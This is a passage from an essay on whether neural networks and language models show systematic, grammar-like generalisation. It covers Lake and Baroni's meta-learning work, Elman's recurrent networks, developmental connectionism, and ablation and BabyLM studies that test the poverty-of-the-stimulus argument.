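Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023) got a network to pass the "jump" test by changing how they trained it. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they used an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny compared with language models. They called the training method meta-learning (learning how to learn) for compositionality.

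The network was trained on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Each episode gave it some example phrases with their meanings, followed by new phrases to interpret. A word that meant "red" in one episode could mean "repeat three times" in another, so memorising meanings was useless. Working out the words from the examples and combining them correctly helped in every episode. After training, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network a grammar it had not seen before.

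People recruited online were given the same grammar as the network, and the results cover only the 25 who passed attention checks. They saw 14 examples in which made-up words stood for sequences of coloured circles. "Dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeated the colour before it three times, while "kiki" swapped the order of what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. The hardest items combined these operations. People gave exactly the answer the grammar required in 80.7% of cases, and in 72.5% of cases where the answer was longer than any in the examples. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8%.

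The close match is partly by design. Lake and Baroni had noticed that people make certain kinds of mistake, such as treating every word as the name of a colour, and included these in the network's training at about the human rate. More impressively, in the most systematic of ten training runs, the network got everything right when it always gave its top answer. On the "jump" test, a transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the commands wrong. The new training, which repeatedly swapped the meanings of words for this test, reduced the error rate to 0.22%.

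The network failed, however, whenever the SCAN test required longer sequences of actions than it had practised. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of turning English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new task resembles the practised tasks, even if the particular items are new. Critics go further and regard the network as a sophisticated pattern matcher that never acquired the rules. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe work by Goodale and Mascarenhas and by Woydt and colleagues in which the network failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, such as more repetitions than it had practised.

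I think the critics are right about its limits, but the experiment still shows something important about the nativist argument.

 

The two transformers given the "jump" test had the same standard design, with no added symbolic machinery. The difference in their training alone turned almost total failure into almost total success. So engineers did not have to build in whatever the failing network lacked. Lake and Baroni say that practising on a long series of related grammars is not a realistic model of childhood, although children may well improve their ability to combine words through some kind of practice.

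### Symbol-like machinery inside language models

Large language models get something like this practice from ordinary text, without anyone arranging it. Documents constantly introduce new names, terms and tasks and then use them again, and a model that can pick them up from context predicts the text better. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, treat this ability to learn from a prompt as a form of meta-learning. They also cite evidence that about 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

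Fluent output doesn't show how a model produces it, so researchers have also studied the inner workings of networks. They identify the parts of a network that are active during a task, alter them, and check whether the output changes as expected. One mechanism they found addresses the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Suppose a prompt says that Ann lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome. The model has to keep track of who lives where, not just which people and cities were mentioned. Millière and Buckner describe a 2023 study by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that language models do this with "binding ID" vectors. In effect, the model adds one tag to both Ann and Paris and another to both Bob and Rome. Like Smolensky's scheme, this stores structure by adding vectors, but here the mechanism developed in training.

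Other studies have found more mechanisms of this kind. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, specialise in copying, largely regardless of what they copy. Researchers have extracted "function vectors" from a model while it works through a few examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When they insert the vector for opposites into an unrelated prompt, the model gives opposites there too. In a transformer trained on an artificial task, Wu and colleagues (2025) found circuits that keep track of the values of variables by using the network's vectors as addressable memory.

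These mechanisms can be fragile. One well-studied circuit identifies who receives the drink in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to ...", but Griffiths and colleagues note that it fails when the syntax changes slightly. Researchers find the same components in different tasks and languages, so the components seem to be reusable, but a general rule should still work when the wording changes.

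Griffiths and colleagues use this evidence to argue against inferring symbols in the head from systematic behaviour. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses. Aerodynamics explains what a bird must do to fly, while feathers and muscles explain how it does it. Similarly, logic and grammar may describe the problems that minds solve, even if minds solve them more as a neural network would. People used to infer a symbolic procedure from the way humans combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly. Networks now do all three to a considerable degree, so these abilities are no longer good evidence of a symbolic procedure.

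This is a convincing reply to the claim that only symbol systems could behave this way. It does not show that human thought lacks symbols, and Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that it shows this. They also allow that networks may behave systematically because they have come to implement a symbol system, in which case Fodor and Pylyshyn's fourth premise would apply. They expect the actual mechanism to fall somewhere between a symbol system and one with nothing symbol-like in it.

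Where the mechanism came from matters more for a forecast than what it is called. If language models do contain symbol systems, then Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that systematic thought needs symbols, and a network acquired them by adjusting its weights. A nativist who expects AGI to be far off because learning can't produce symbolic structure would then be basing the forecast on a mistake, even though the nativist's theory of thought was right. However, the models were helped a lot by their training data, which includes natural language, mathematics and computer code, all symbolic systems that people had already developed. Networks trained on about as much language as a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

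### Where recombination still fails

Networks are much better at putting new words into familiar structures than at handling new structures. Suppose a network's training data includes "Emma saw the dog in the park", where "in the park" describes the object, but no sentence such as "The dog in the park saw Emma", where it describes the subject. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers get nearly everything right on artificial tests with familiar words in new positions, but fail almost completely on new structures like this one. SCAN's "jump" test, with its 99.27% error rate, is an exception to the success with words. Some of the failures come from the tests. Another group found that the networks were relying on accidental features of how one benchmark's answers were written, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence. The networks did much better when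 the researchers removed these features without changing the meanings.

Those experiments used small networks with deliberately restricted training data, so they are weak evidence of how often a large model will meet a structure that is new to it. But large models also make mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues report that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a language model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request, and that image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests in 2023 suggested that GPT-4 still struggled with systematicity, but much stronger models have since replaced it. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a gap between models and people remains, but that it is smaller than ever.

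These results show that networks can be systematic, over a range that depends heavily on their training. They don't provide the guarantee that Fodor and McLaughlin asked for. The same transformer design failed the "jump" test after one kind of training and passed it after another, so the design alone can't explain why a mind must be systematic. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought" and argues that the supposed conflict with connectionism can be defused, but that connectionist models still can't meet a "hard" version of the challenge.

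AGI may not need a guarantee that it will recombine what it knows correctly. On Lake and Baroni's test, people followed the grammar in only about four out of five cases, even though they could see the examples throughout. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably have attributed the errors to lapses of attention or memory, as they did when people struggled with "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". But an employer deciding whether a machine can do a person's job would care how often it fails, and on which tasks, whatever the reason. A forecaster who expects poor recombination to hold AI back therefore has to argue that wider training will leave important gaps. The best evidence for that so far is the failures on longer and more deeply nested sequences.

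## Developmental connectionism and its path to scaling optimism

Around 1990, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman built a neural network that takes in a sentence word by word and predicts the next word, the same task language models are trained on today. Nested clauses were already hard for neural networks then. Elman belonged to a group of researchers who used networks to study how children develop. Some of their methods reached modern AI, but their theory gave biology a large role, so the group was only partly a forerunner of today's confidence in scaling.

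### A network with a memory

Many earlier networks, including the one that learned the past tense, received their whole input at once. Such a network needs enough input units for the longest possible sentence, and it treats a familiar pattern as new if the pattern starts a little later. For example, it treats 011100000 and 000111000 as very different, although the second is the first moved two places to the right.

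Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave the network a memory instead. Between its input and output layers is a hidden layer, and an extra set of "context" units stores a copy of that layer's last state. For each word:

1. The input units receive the current word, while the context units still hold the previous hidden state.
2. Both feed into the hidden layer, which takes on a new state.
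3. The hidden layer feeds the output units, which give the network's guess at the next word.
4. The training program compares the guess with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly.
5. The new hidden state replaces the old one in the context units.

In symbols, the hidden state at step *t* is

h_t = f(W x_t + U h_(t−1))

Here *x_t* is the current word, *W* and *U* are weights, and *f* keeps each result between 0 and 1. Since h_(t−1) depended on the state before it, the network can retain traces of much earlier words. Nobody specifies what it should retain, and training favours whatever helps it predict.

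Elman first tried this on a string of 0s and 1s in which every third digit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched. The other digits were random. The network couldn't predict the third digit from the second alone, so it had to retain the first. After 600 passes through 3,000 digits, its error dropped at every third digit and stayed high elsewhere.

He then joined 200 short sentences into one stream of letters without spaces. The network's error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so the peaks roughly marked where words begin. They were an imperfect guide because some words start with other words, as "they" starts with "the".

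For the best-known experiment, a program filled templates such as "human, eating verb, food" with words from a vocabulary of 29. It produced 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". Elman coded each word as a row of 31 digits with a single 1, so the code for "cat" was no more like the code for "dog" than like the code for "smash". A network with 150 hidden units went through the sentences six times. It could not predict the next word with certainty, since several words can follow "woman smash", but its outputs came close to the true probabilities. On a measure where 1 means the outputs are exactly proportional to those probabilities, it averaged 0.916.

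Elman then averaged the hidden states that each word produced and grouped the words by how similar their averages were. Nouns separated from verbs, and among the nouns, living things separated from objects, people from animals, and food from breakable things. The verbs divided according to whether they take an object. None of these categories appeared in the input, but "man" and "woman" can come before the same verbs, so a network that represents them similarly will predict well. When Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training, "zog" took its place in the groups.

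Elman had built the categories into the templates. But the network recovered them from word order alone, whereas many theories of language learning had assumed that children are born with categories such as noun and verb. The network had no information about what words such as "cookie" refer to, and McClelland joked that its task was like learning a language by listening to the radio. Elman agreed that a more realistic learner would connect words with its surroundings, and wrote that prediction "is not the major goal of the language learner".

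### Starting small

Elman's next language had clauses inside clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" rather than "sees", a network has to remember "boys" across the words in between. Elman (1993) reported in *Learning and development in neural networks* that the network failed when it trained on the full language from the start. It sometimes matched the main verb to a distant subject but made agreement errors, such as "girl chase", in the clause between them.

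Either of two changes solved the problem. In one version, Elman began with 10,000 simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones by 25 percentage points at a time until all were complex. In the other, the network received the full language throughout, but Elman wiped its memory after every three or four words. He lengthened this interval in stages and finally left the memory intact. The first stage took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the network then learned quickly.

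This result offered a new answer to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that a learner who receives only correct sentences cannot reliably identify the grammar if the possible languages are as varied as human ones seem to be. Parents rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical, so many linguists took the proof as support for universal grammar. Elman suggested that a child's short memory, which is innate but isn't knowledge of grammar, might partly make up for the lack of correction by keeping the child from processing long sentences until they have learned the simple patterns.

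The benefit of starting with simple sentences depended on narrow conditions. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) trained similar networks on six languages, with 20 runs for each language and training order. Five of the languages also had rules of meaning, for instance that only dogs bark. Networks that began with simple sentences did not do better in any of the six languages, and overall they did worse. Starting simple was especially harmful in the language most like Elman's. It helped only in an extreme case, where every sentence was complex and the inner clauses had no connection with the main clause.

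Rohde and Plaut also tried training settings close to Elman's. Starting with the full language still worked better, but the error was about 20 times higher than with their own settings. So Elman's first networks may have failed because of how he trained them rather than because the language was too hard. Rohde and Plaut did not directly test the version with a growing memory, but they wrote that preliminary results pointed the same way.

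They explained that such networks start small anyway, learning links between neighbouring words first and then building on them to learn longer ones. Prediction also supplies some of the correction that Gold's learner lacked, because when the network expects a word that doesn't come, the error changes its weights. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) used this to argue against the need for innate constraints on language. Marcus (1999) replied under the same main title, questioning whether such networks could remove the need for domain-specific learning devices.

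The failure to find Elman's effect weakened the developmental part of his theory but strengthened the part about learning. If a network learns best when it is trained on the whole language from the start, its training doesn't need to be staged to imitate childhood.

### Three ways to be innate

Elman and his colleagues Elizabeth Bates, Mark Johnson, Annette Karmiloff-Smith, Domenico Parisi and Kim Plunkett set out their general theory in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996). They thought people often call a behaviour innate without saying exactly what is inborn, and they distinguished three possibilities. Elman gives examples of each in *Origins of language* (1999).

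| What is innate | In a brain | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | The precise connections between neurons | Weights that someone sets before training |
| Architecture | Types of neuron, layers, links between regions | The learning rule, the number of layers, whether the network has a memory |
| Timing | When cells divide and when connections grow or die back | The order of the training data, or units added during training |

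Innate representations correspond roughly to *k*, innate knowledge, in Marcus's formula. The six researchers accepted that architecture and timing are largely innate. They thought innate representations were possible in principle, and Elman cited the worm *C. elegans*, whose genetically identical members have almost identical wiring. But they argued that higher-level human knowledge, such as grammar, is probably never innate in this sense.

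One of their reasons was the size of the genome. *Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998) compared the roughly 100 trillion connections in the human brain with about a million genes, most of which do not help to build the nervous system. Biologists now put the number of genes at about 20,000, which makes the mismatch larger. However, the mismatch rules out only a genome that lists every connection. A short set of instructions can produce a large regular structure, and innate knowledge might need only a small part of the brain. Bates and colleagues considered both replies and relied more on evidence from the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

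That evidence is stronger. When experimenters redirected signals from an animal's eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, that part developed a map of the visual field. When they moved pieces of cortex from one region to another, the pieces took on the function of the new region. Children with early damage to the left hemisphere usually reach normal language, although similar damage can leave an adult permanently unable to speak properly. Regions of the cortex may still differ at birth. Children with damage to the left temporal region are slower to start producing words and grammar, which suggests that this region begins with some advantage. Bates and colleagues proposed that it is good at picking out fine detail in general, and that language comes to depend on it for that reason.

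*Rethinking Innateness* also disputed a famous case of a supposed gene for grammar. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported that some members of a British family, the KE family, had inherited a problem with regular endings such as the -ed in "walked" but could still handle irregular forms. Pinker used the case as evidence for separate mechanisms. Gopnik's past-tense test had only four verbs, "kissed", "walked", "went" and "was". A London group later ran much broader tests, which showed that the disorder was genetic but not specific to grammar. The affected relatives had trouble with regular and irregular forms alike, scored about 20 points lower than their unaffected relatives on both verbal and non-verbal IQ, and had severe difficulty controlling the mouth and tongue.

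All this counts against knowledge that is wired in connection by connection, but nativists don't have to believe in that. An architecture could favour one domain over others. For example, in a model of how chicks learn to recognise their mother, a crude inborn system biases what the chick attends to, and a second system learns from what the chick sees. A similar bias towards faces or speech in human infants could count as domain-specific innate structure without containing any innate representation. The book allows that language and other uniquely human activities probably helped to shape the brain. Bates and colleagues replied that architecture can't hold anything as detailed as a universal grammar. They may be right, but core knowledge of objects and agents might need much less detail.

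The book states "We are not empiricists" and calls the blank slate doomed to failure. Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998), in *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is ‘Innate’?*, distinguished theories partly by how rich and domain-specific the innate part is in each. By that standard the group was close to empiricism, despite rejecting the label, because it held that people probably acquire most domain-specific abilities through domain-general means.

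### Emergence and the exchange of 2010

If grammar is not innate, something else must explain why languages resemble each other. The group proposed emergentism, the view that rules and concepts arise from the interaction of learning, body, environment and simple constraints. A soap bubble is round because a sphere encloses its air with the least surface, not because anything in the soap specifies a sphere. Bates and colleagues suggested that grammars are likewise the possible solutions to a problem all speakers share. Speakers have to fit meanings with many dimensions into a single line of words, using a human memory and a human mouth. All languages might then have similar features even if no child is born knowing them.

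This shows how universal features could arise without innate grammar, but an explanation would have to derive particular features of languages from the problem. Bates and colleagues admitted that metaphors like the bubble "do not constitute a convincing theory of complex cognition", but they hoped that networks would supply the missing detail.

By 2010 the emergentists' main rivals included researchers who modelled thought as probabilistic reasoning over structured hypotheses. Suppose a child hears a new word three times, each time for a different Dalmatian. The word might mean "dog" or "Dalmatian". If one dog in ten is a Dalmatian, three random dogs would all be Dalmatians one time in a thousand, so the evidence favours "Dalmatian" by 1,000 to 1. A child who started out thinking "dog" 20 times more likely should now think "Dalmatian" 50 times more likely. This explains how a few examples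 can teach so much, but the modeller has to supply the two hypotheses and the starting odds.

Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues defended this approach in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They proposed starting from the problem the mind has to solve, working out the ideal solution, and then asking which representations and inductive biases best match what people do. In the same journal, McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues argued in *Letting structure emerge* (2010) that the structures in such models are abstractions, "occasionally useful but often misleading", with no real basis in the processes that produce thought. On their view, a network with enough experience of words and animals could come to prefer "Dalmatian" without containing a list of hypotheses.

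Connectionists and probabilistic modelers disagreed about whether to specify a learner's biases explicitly or let them emerge from its architecture and training. This differs from the dispute between empiricists and nativists, since the hypotheses in a probabilistic model can be learned or innate. Engineers have mostly let the biases emerge. They don't give a language model a list of possible word meanings, for example, though this doesn't settle how people learn what words mean.

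### What reached modern AI

Elman's network directly influenced machine learning. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained an early version on strings from a simple artificial grammar and found that it could learn to recognise valid strings perfectly. They presented this work, *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, at the conference now called NeurIPS, which became one of the field's largest. In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998) trained Elman networks on natural language to predict the category of the next word. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues built a language model for speech recognition and called its design an Elman network.

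People also moved between the fields. Geoffrey Hinton worked with Rumelhart and McClelland in the 1980s and co-wrote the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the method of adjusting weights that Elman used and language models still use. Hinton later worked at Google, and his student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Matthew Botvinick, a co-author of the 2010 emergentist paper, later led neuroscience research at DeepMind. In recent lectures, Hinton has presented a small network he built in 1985 as a forerunner of today's language models. It learned facts about two family trees by predicting the last item in each fact. His account places the origin of language models in early connectionism, but not in the developmental work that led to *Rethinking Innateness*.

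Not everyone in this circle was optimistic about AGI. Elman adapted his design from one by Michael Jordan, which fed back the network's outputs instead of its hidden states. Jordan became a leading figure in machine learning and a prominent critic of talk about human-level AI.

Other similarities are weaker evidence of descent. Claude Shannon was studying the prediction of the next letter in English around 1950, so a later engineer could have taken up prediction without reading Elman. Transformers use attention instead of a copied hidden layer, but like Elman's network, they show that prediction can force a learner to discover categories nobody labelled. Elman also noticed that longer and more complex sequences can be easier to learn if they contain more structure, and Rohde and Plaut found that starting with the full language worked better than starting with a simplified one. Both results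 fit today's practice of training on huge amounts of varied text, but neither involved a large network. Rohde and Plaut's had 6,936 weights and a vocabulary of 26 words.

The belief that bigger models will keep improving has better-documented sources than developmental connectionism. One is Sutton's reading of the history of AI. Another is a 2020 finding by the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, that the prediction error of language models falls along smooth curves as parameters, data and computation grow. A nativist can accept those curves as readily as an empiricist. The developmental school helped to provide the tools and an early demonstration of what a network can learn from prediction, but there is little evidence that it was the source of confidence in scaling.

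Developmental connectionists did not predict in their own writings that scale would be enough. *Rethinking Innateness* complains that most networks of the time did one task each and took in whatever their trainers fed them, while babies choose what to look at and act to reach goals. It holds that evolution, not learning, supplies many of the basic goals. It calls for models that interact with other people, and admits that its own models do not address planning, reasoning or theory building. The book calls development nature's solution to the "scaling problem" in AI, but this refers to getting complex behaviour from a small amount of genetic information, and it recommends a long childhood rather than a larger brain.

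### How far deep learning vindicates them

*The New Associationism* offers a way to judge the school by later developments. Associationists hold that people and animals learn by gradually forming and adjusting links in response to experience. The paper argues that the wide reach of learning from prediction errors supports a modest version of this view.

To use that kind of learning, someone has to turn each task into a prediction problem. Language is easy, since the next word in a text serves as the right answer. For pictures, engineers add random noise to an image and train a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Chess is harder because the result comes only at the end of the game and doesn't show which moves were good. A program can instead learn to predict how promising each position is, using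 its own estimates from later in the game as the answers.

These successes largely vindicate the developmental connectionists' claim that general learning methods can produce specialised abilities. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were "principled reasons" why networks could not explain structured thought. According to *The New Associationism*, that position is no longer plausible now that networks write poetry and solve Olympiad mathematics problems. It adds that a trained network need not work by association. A model can reason through a problem in steps even though it acquired that ability through millions of small corrections.

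The school's other claims have a mixed record. Its claim that architecture matters has held up well, since the paper credits convolution and attention with much of the success that people attribute to scale. Its emphasis on timing has had less support, at least from Elman's own example. Language models can't settle its claim that the human cortex contains no innate knowledge of grammar, because that claim is about biology.

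Buckner draws a more empiricist conclusion from the same successes. His moderate empiricism accepts innate faculties such as memory, attention and imagination, as long as each can be applied to any subject, and he treats parts of modern networks as rough models of these faculties. His evidence is that the same architectures work in many domains. *The New Associationism* objects that a general learning mechanism is compatible with domain-specific biases. The paper discusses the proposal that evolution has specialised people's perception, attention and motivation for particular subjects while leaving the central learning mechanism general. Most of *Rethinking Innateness* is compatible with this proposal, and many nativists could accept much of it too.

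The paper's most important point for forecasting may be the need to find the right guessing problem. If finding it mattered as much as computing power, scaling alone does not explain past progress. An optimist who cites the paper has to expect either that existing training tasks will produce the remaining human abilities, or that someone will soon find ways to turn those abilities into new training tasks.

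## Learning grammar from a child's share of language

Language models learn grammar by predicting text, but they train on far more language than any child hears. This is why nativists still defend the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, the main argument that people are born with knowledge of language, even though machines now write fluent English.

### Which "is" to move

English speakers turn "The man is happy" into the question "Is the man happy?" by moving "is" to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" in the sentence or to move the main clause's "is", since both rules fit. The rules give different results only for a sentence such as "The man who is tall is happy". Moving the main clause's "is" produces "Is the man who is tall happy?", while moving the first "is" produces "Is the man who tall is happy?", which is not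 English.

Chomsky considered the "first is" rule simpler because it depends only on word order, while the other rule requires the child to divide the sentence into clauses. He also claimed that a person could go through much of life without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is right. A child who looked for the simplest pattern should therefore pick the wrong rule. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind. Those under about four and a half got 38% right, and the older ones 80%. The typical mistake was an extra "is", as in "Is the man who is tall is happy?", and none of the children made the mistake that the "first is" rule would produce. Chomsky's explanation is that children never consider that rule, because they are born expecting grammar to depend on the structure of sentences.

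As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even a sound argument of this kind shows only that something innate fills the gap between what children hear and what they come to know. Showing that it is specific to language takes a further argument. Dupre (2021), in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, gives the example of a general preference for regular rules, which could affect how children learn grammar without making grammar innate.

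Chomsky's claim about what children hear was too strong, because the deciding sentences do occur, though rarely. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) puts them at about 0.2% of the sentences in a collection of speech and simple writing that approximates what children hear. If sentences average ten words, that is about 2,000 examples in 10 million words. An earlier count of speech to children found fewer than one in a thousand sentences.

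It's harder to see how children learn which sentences are ungrammatical. "Selim will sell his car and his bike" is grammatical, but nobody asks "What will Selim sell his car and?" Parents correct children so little that children have to work this out for themselves. They can't conclude that a sentence is ungrammatical just because they've never heard it, since most grammatical sentences are also new to them.

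People use "poverty of the stimulus" for both a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim is that no amount of ordinary language would teach grammar to a learner without innate knowledge of it. Gold's 1967 proof encouraged this view, and some linguists held it until recently. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, cite a 2015 review which argued that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in the right formal structures. The weak claim is that the amount and kind of language a child gets would not be enough. Fluent language models are strong evidence against the strong claim, but poor evidence against the weak one because their training data differs in amount and kind from the language a child gets.

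### How much more language models get

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, while recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens. At that rate, a child hears 20 to 70 million words by age ten. A training set of 20 trillion tokens would contain about 15 trillion words, since an English token averages about three quarters of a word.

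15 trillion ÷ 70 million ≈ 214,000

15 trillion ÷ 20 million = 750,000

The model gets between 200,000 and 750,000 times as much language as the ten-year-old. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need more than two million years to hear that much.

Children have other advantages, since they can see what people are talking about and people respond to what they say. But blind children learn to speak too, so sight can't be essential for learning grammar.

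### Taking the key sentences away

To test the weak claim, researchers train models on much less text and control what is in it. The linguists Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman explained the reasoning in 2022. Suppose a nativist says that nobody could learn a certain construction without hearing a particular kind of sentence, and that children don't hear that kind. In an ablation study, a researcher can delete every sentence of that kind from a body of text, train a model on the rest, and check whether it learns the construction anyway. If it does, those sentences were not necessary, at least for that model.

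The result is evidence about children only if the model has no other advantage that makes up for the missing sentences, such as a thousand times more text. The model must also lack a built-in bias towards the right grammar, or its success would show only that a learner with such a bias can succeed, as nativists say. Nobody writes grammatical rules into a transformer, but its attention mechanism might give it a mild bias towards structure.

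Researchers usually test whether a language model has learned grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, because a sentence's probability depends on much besides grammar. Futrell and Mahowald point out that GPT-2 assigns "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the words in the first sentence are more common. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" differ only in the verb, so a difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

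In one ablation study, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on simplified English in which the subject always stood next to its verb, so the verb agreed with both the subject and the nearest noun. When the subject was no longer the nearest noun, the models still made the verb agree with the subject. The group also trained models on sentences from earlier work on questions. The earlier networks, which had learned to convert statements into questions, had picked up the "first is" rule, but Ahuja's models, which learned to predict text, favoured the structural rule. So a learner's bias can come from its training task as well as its design. These sentences were artificial, however. When Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained models on 9.6 million words of real conversations with children, the models did not follow the structural rule.

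Yang and colleagues have run the broadest test so far. They assembled sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, because estimates of what children hear by age five range from 6 to 60 million, and about three quarters of each set was transcribed speech. They then removed the key sentences for four constructions that nativists often cite:

- yes/no questions like the one about the tall man
- "islands", phrases that a question can't reach into, as in "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?"
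- reflexives, as in the faulty "The boy said the girl likes himself"
- "wanna", which works in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a transformer assigned the higher probability to the correct sentence. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

| Construction | 10 million words, key sentences removed | 50 million words, key sentences removed | 100 million words, nothing removed | GPT-2 |
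|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

On all four, the models did better than guessing after only 10 million words and without the key sentences, though only barely for reflexives. GPT-2 probably does badly on "wanna" because people rarely write the word. Questions are the textbook case, and there the models got no better with five or even ten times as much text. Putting the key sentences back made no consistent difference either, so a lack of those sentences wasn't what held the models back.

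Children improve much faster. On tests of reflexives, they go from 57.5% correct at about age four to 89.4% at about six, while the model was still at 73.1% after 100 million words. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because children in these studies had to produce a sentence or act one out, which is harder than choosing between two. If anything, this means the models are further behind on questions than the percentages show.

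Yang and colleagues tested whether innate structure would help by adding three kinds to models trained on the 10-million-word set. They trained one model on nested brackets before it saw any English, steered another's attention along the grammatical tree of each sentence, and gave a third a strong preference for recent words that faded during training, much like the growing memory in Elman's network. The changes improved scores on general tests of grammar, with the tree-guided model doing best. On the four constructions, the gains were smaller and inconsistent: the tree-guided model improved on questions and reflexives but not on islands. This counts against the idea that any push towards structure would close the gap, but it doesn't rule out innate grammar, since the researchers tried only one version of each bias.

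### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest since 2023, invites researchers to train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Even a child who hears 7 million words a year doesn't reach 100 million until about age 14. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences covering 12 areas of English grammar.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, compared the leading entries with related work. The best model on BLiMP was GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people agree with the official answers a little under 90% of the time, and a group's majority answer matches them 96% of the time. The 86% score looks close to the individual human rate, but BLiMP mostly covers grammar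 that turns up in any large text, and scores in the same review were lower on the rarer constructions that nativists care about.

The word limits also make the models look like more efficient learners than they are. Most models go through their text several times, and the rules now allow up to ten passes, so a "100-million-word" model may process a billion words. The organisers argue that people can also return to language they remember. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers don't justify this, and that a child hears each sentence once. Another problem is that only about 19% of GPT-BERT's training text was transcribed speech, while a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by a larger language model. That larger model had trained on far more than 100 million words, and its writing may have made some of what it learned easier for GPT-BERT to pick up. Yang and colleagues'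 data has a milder form of this problem, since about a tenth of their 10-million-word set is AI-written children's stories.

GPT-BERT is also an odd model of a listener because it learns to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, as well as to predict the next word. A GPT-2 model that learned only to predict the next word scored 75% after training on 100 million words.

Progress on BLiMP has been slow. The winner of the first contest had already reached 80% with 10 million words, one point below GPT-BERT. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most popular strategy was again to control the order of the training material, often from easy to hard. But the entries that did best changed the model's design or its training task. One winner was a diffusion model, which learns to restore damaged text. These results fit Rohde and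 Plaut's failure to find a benefit from starting small. The fourth contest, announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which should help to show how much of this is specific to English.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that the contests have neither refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus nor shown that innate grammar is necessary. That seems right. They also argue that models must learn differently from children, because replacing conversation with Wikipedia often makes little difference to the scores. The evidence for this is mixed, since Yang and colleagues found that their child-oriented text worked better than Wikipedia for questions, reflexives and "wanna".

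### Languages no child would learn

Pinker and Prince objected that the past-tense network could just as easily learn to reverse words. More recently, Chomsky and others have made a similar argument, that if a language model learns possible and impossible languages equally well, we can't use it to explain why human languages are the way they are.

In 2024 Julie Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald and two colleagues tested this by training small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words. Others had a rule based on counting, such as putting the marker for singular or plural four words after the verb. The researchers compared how well each model predicted its own language as training went on, and found that the models learned ordinary English best.

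In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell objected that only two of the altered languages had proved harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that all of them were harder. The size of the differences also matters. Randomly shuffled text is harder for any learner to predict because it has less pattern. The counting rules are a better test because they are perfectly regular, yet people don't use them.

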